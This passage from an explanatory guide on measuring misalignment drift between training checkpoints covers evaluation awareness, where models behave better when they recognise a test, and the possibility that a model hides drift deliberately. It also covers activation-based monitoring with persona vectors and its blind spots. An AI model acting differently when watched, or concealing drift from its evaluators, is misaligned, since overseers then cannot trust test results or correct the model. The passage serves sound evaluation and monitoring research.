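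Budathoki and colleagues tested every model with the markers. Training without the markers may therefore have preserved the model's refusals, or it may have weakened them mainly on prompts without markers, which the test left out. The conditional misalignment experiments make the second possibility worth checking. A tester should save the exact text each checkpoint receives, because a template update can also add a default system prompt. If the template has to change, she can run both checkpoints with both versions to separate the effect of the template from the effect of training.

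### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and training can make it recognise tests more often. Suppose it accepts oversight 95 per cent of the time when it recognises the test and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 10 to 50 per cent between checkpoints, its score rises from 81.5 to 87.5 per cent, even though its behaviour in each situation hasn't changed. If recognition rises only under the plain prompt, the result will look like conditional drift.

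The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In one study of open models, adding or removing remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning had little effect on its answers. Other studies found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse harmful requests more often, and that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour. The review also cites a study in which such remarks became more common during reinforcement learning.

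Counting a model's remarks about testing isn't enough to solve the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in contexts that resembled tests. After they removed all detected remarks about testing from one model's reasoning, there was still a gap of 7 points in how often it used the habit in the two kinds of context. In a second model, the gap was 65 points.

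Kaplan had judges rate how much his questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This is some reassurance about accidental drift, but it can't rule out that a model is hiding drift deliberately. A tester can add questions based on real users' messages and treat resemblance to a test as another context dimension. If scores improve from one checkpoint to the next on obvious tests but not on realistic requests, the results don't support a claim of overall improvement.

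### What internal measures add

Developers can also look for drift in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in these activations that correspond to traits. To find one, researchers record the average activations when the model shows the trait, h⁺, and when it shows the opposite, h⁻. The direction d and the drift at checkpoint k are

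d = (h⁺ − h⁻)/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

drift = (hₖ − h₀) · d

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and h₀ and hₖ are the average activations on a fixed set of prompts before training and at checkpoint k. The dot gives the distance moved along d.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) combined seven such directions, including honesty and power-seeking, to predict harmful behaviour. They tested the method on 468 checkpoints from held-out training data. It missed 1.8 per cent of the checkpoints with more than 6 per cent misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the rest. In 20 of 24 harmful training runs, it flagged a problem at or before the checkpoint where misaligned answers passed 6 per cent.

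These measures need no judge, and they can reveal drift that doesn't show in a model's answers. At the 75 per cent dose, Qwen's power-seeking measure had moved 71 per cent as far as it did at the full dose. Its behaviour with reasoning off had moved by the same proportion, but its answers with reasoning on had barely changed.

But activations also change for harmless reasons. In Kaplan's study, training Qwen on correct advice shifted its power-seeking measure without making its answers on self-interest less aligned. This shift was about twice as large as the one caused by then adding the harmful content. Nghiem and colleagues found that two training runs moved Llama equally far along the main direction of drift, although one led to 4 per cent misaligned answers and the other to 29 per cent. A tester therefore needs to compare the distance with that from a similar but harmless training run,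 and may have to recalibrate the method for a new model or kind of training.

Averaging activations over many prompts can dilute conditional drift, just as averaging answers does. Nghiem and colleagues used 115 neutral prompts. A tester should calculate the measure separately for each cell to look for this drift, because activations also vary with the subject of a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models' activations often moved away from their usual assistant role during long conversations about philosophy or therapy but generally stayed stable during coding.

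Activations can also suggest contexts that the sweep left out. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that comparing activations before and after training on a narrow subject can reveal that subject. If the traces suggest cooking, for example, the tester can add cooking questions to the next sweep, even if she has never seen the training data.
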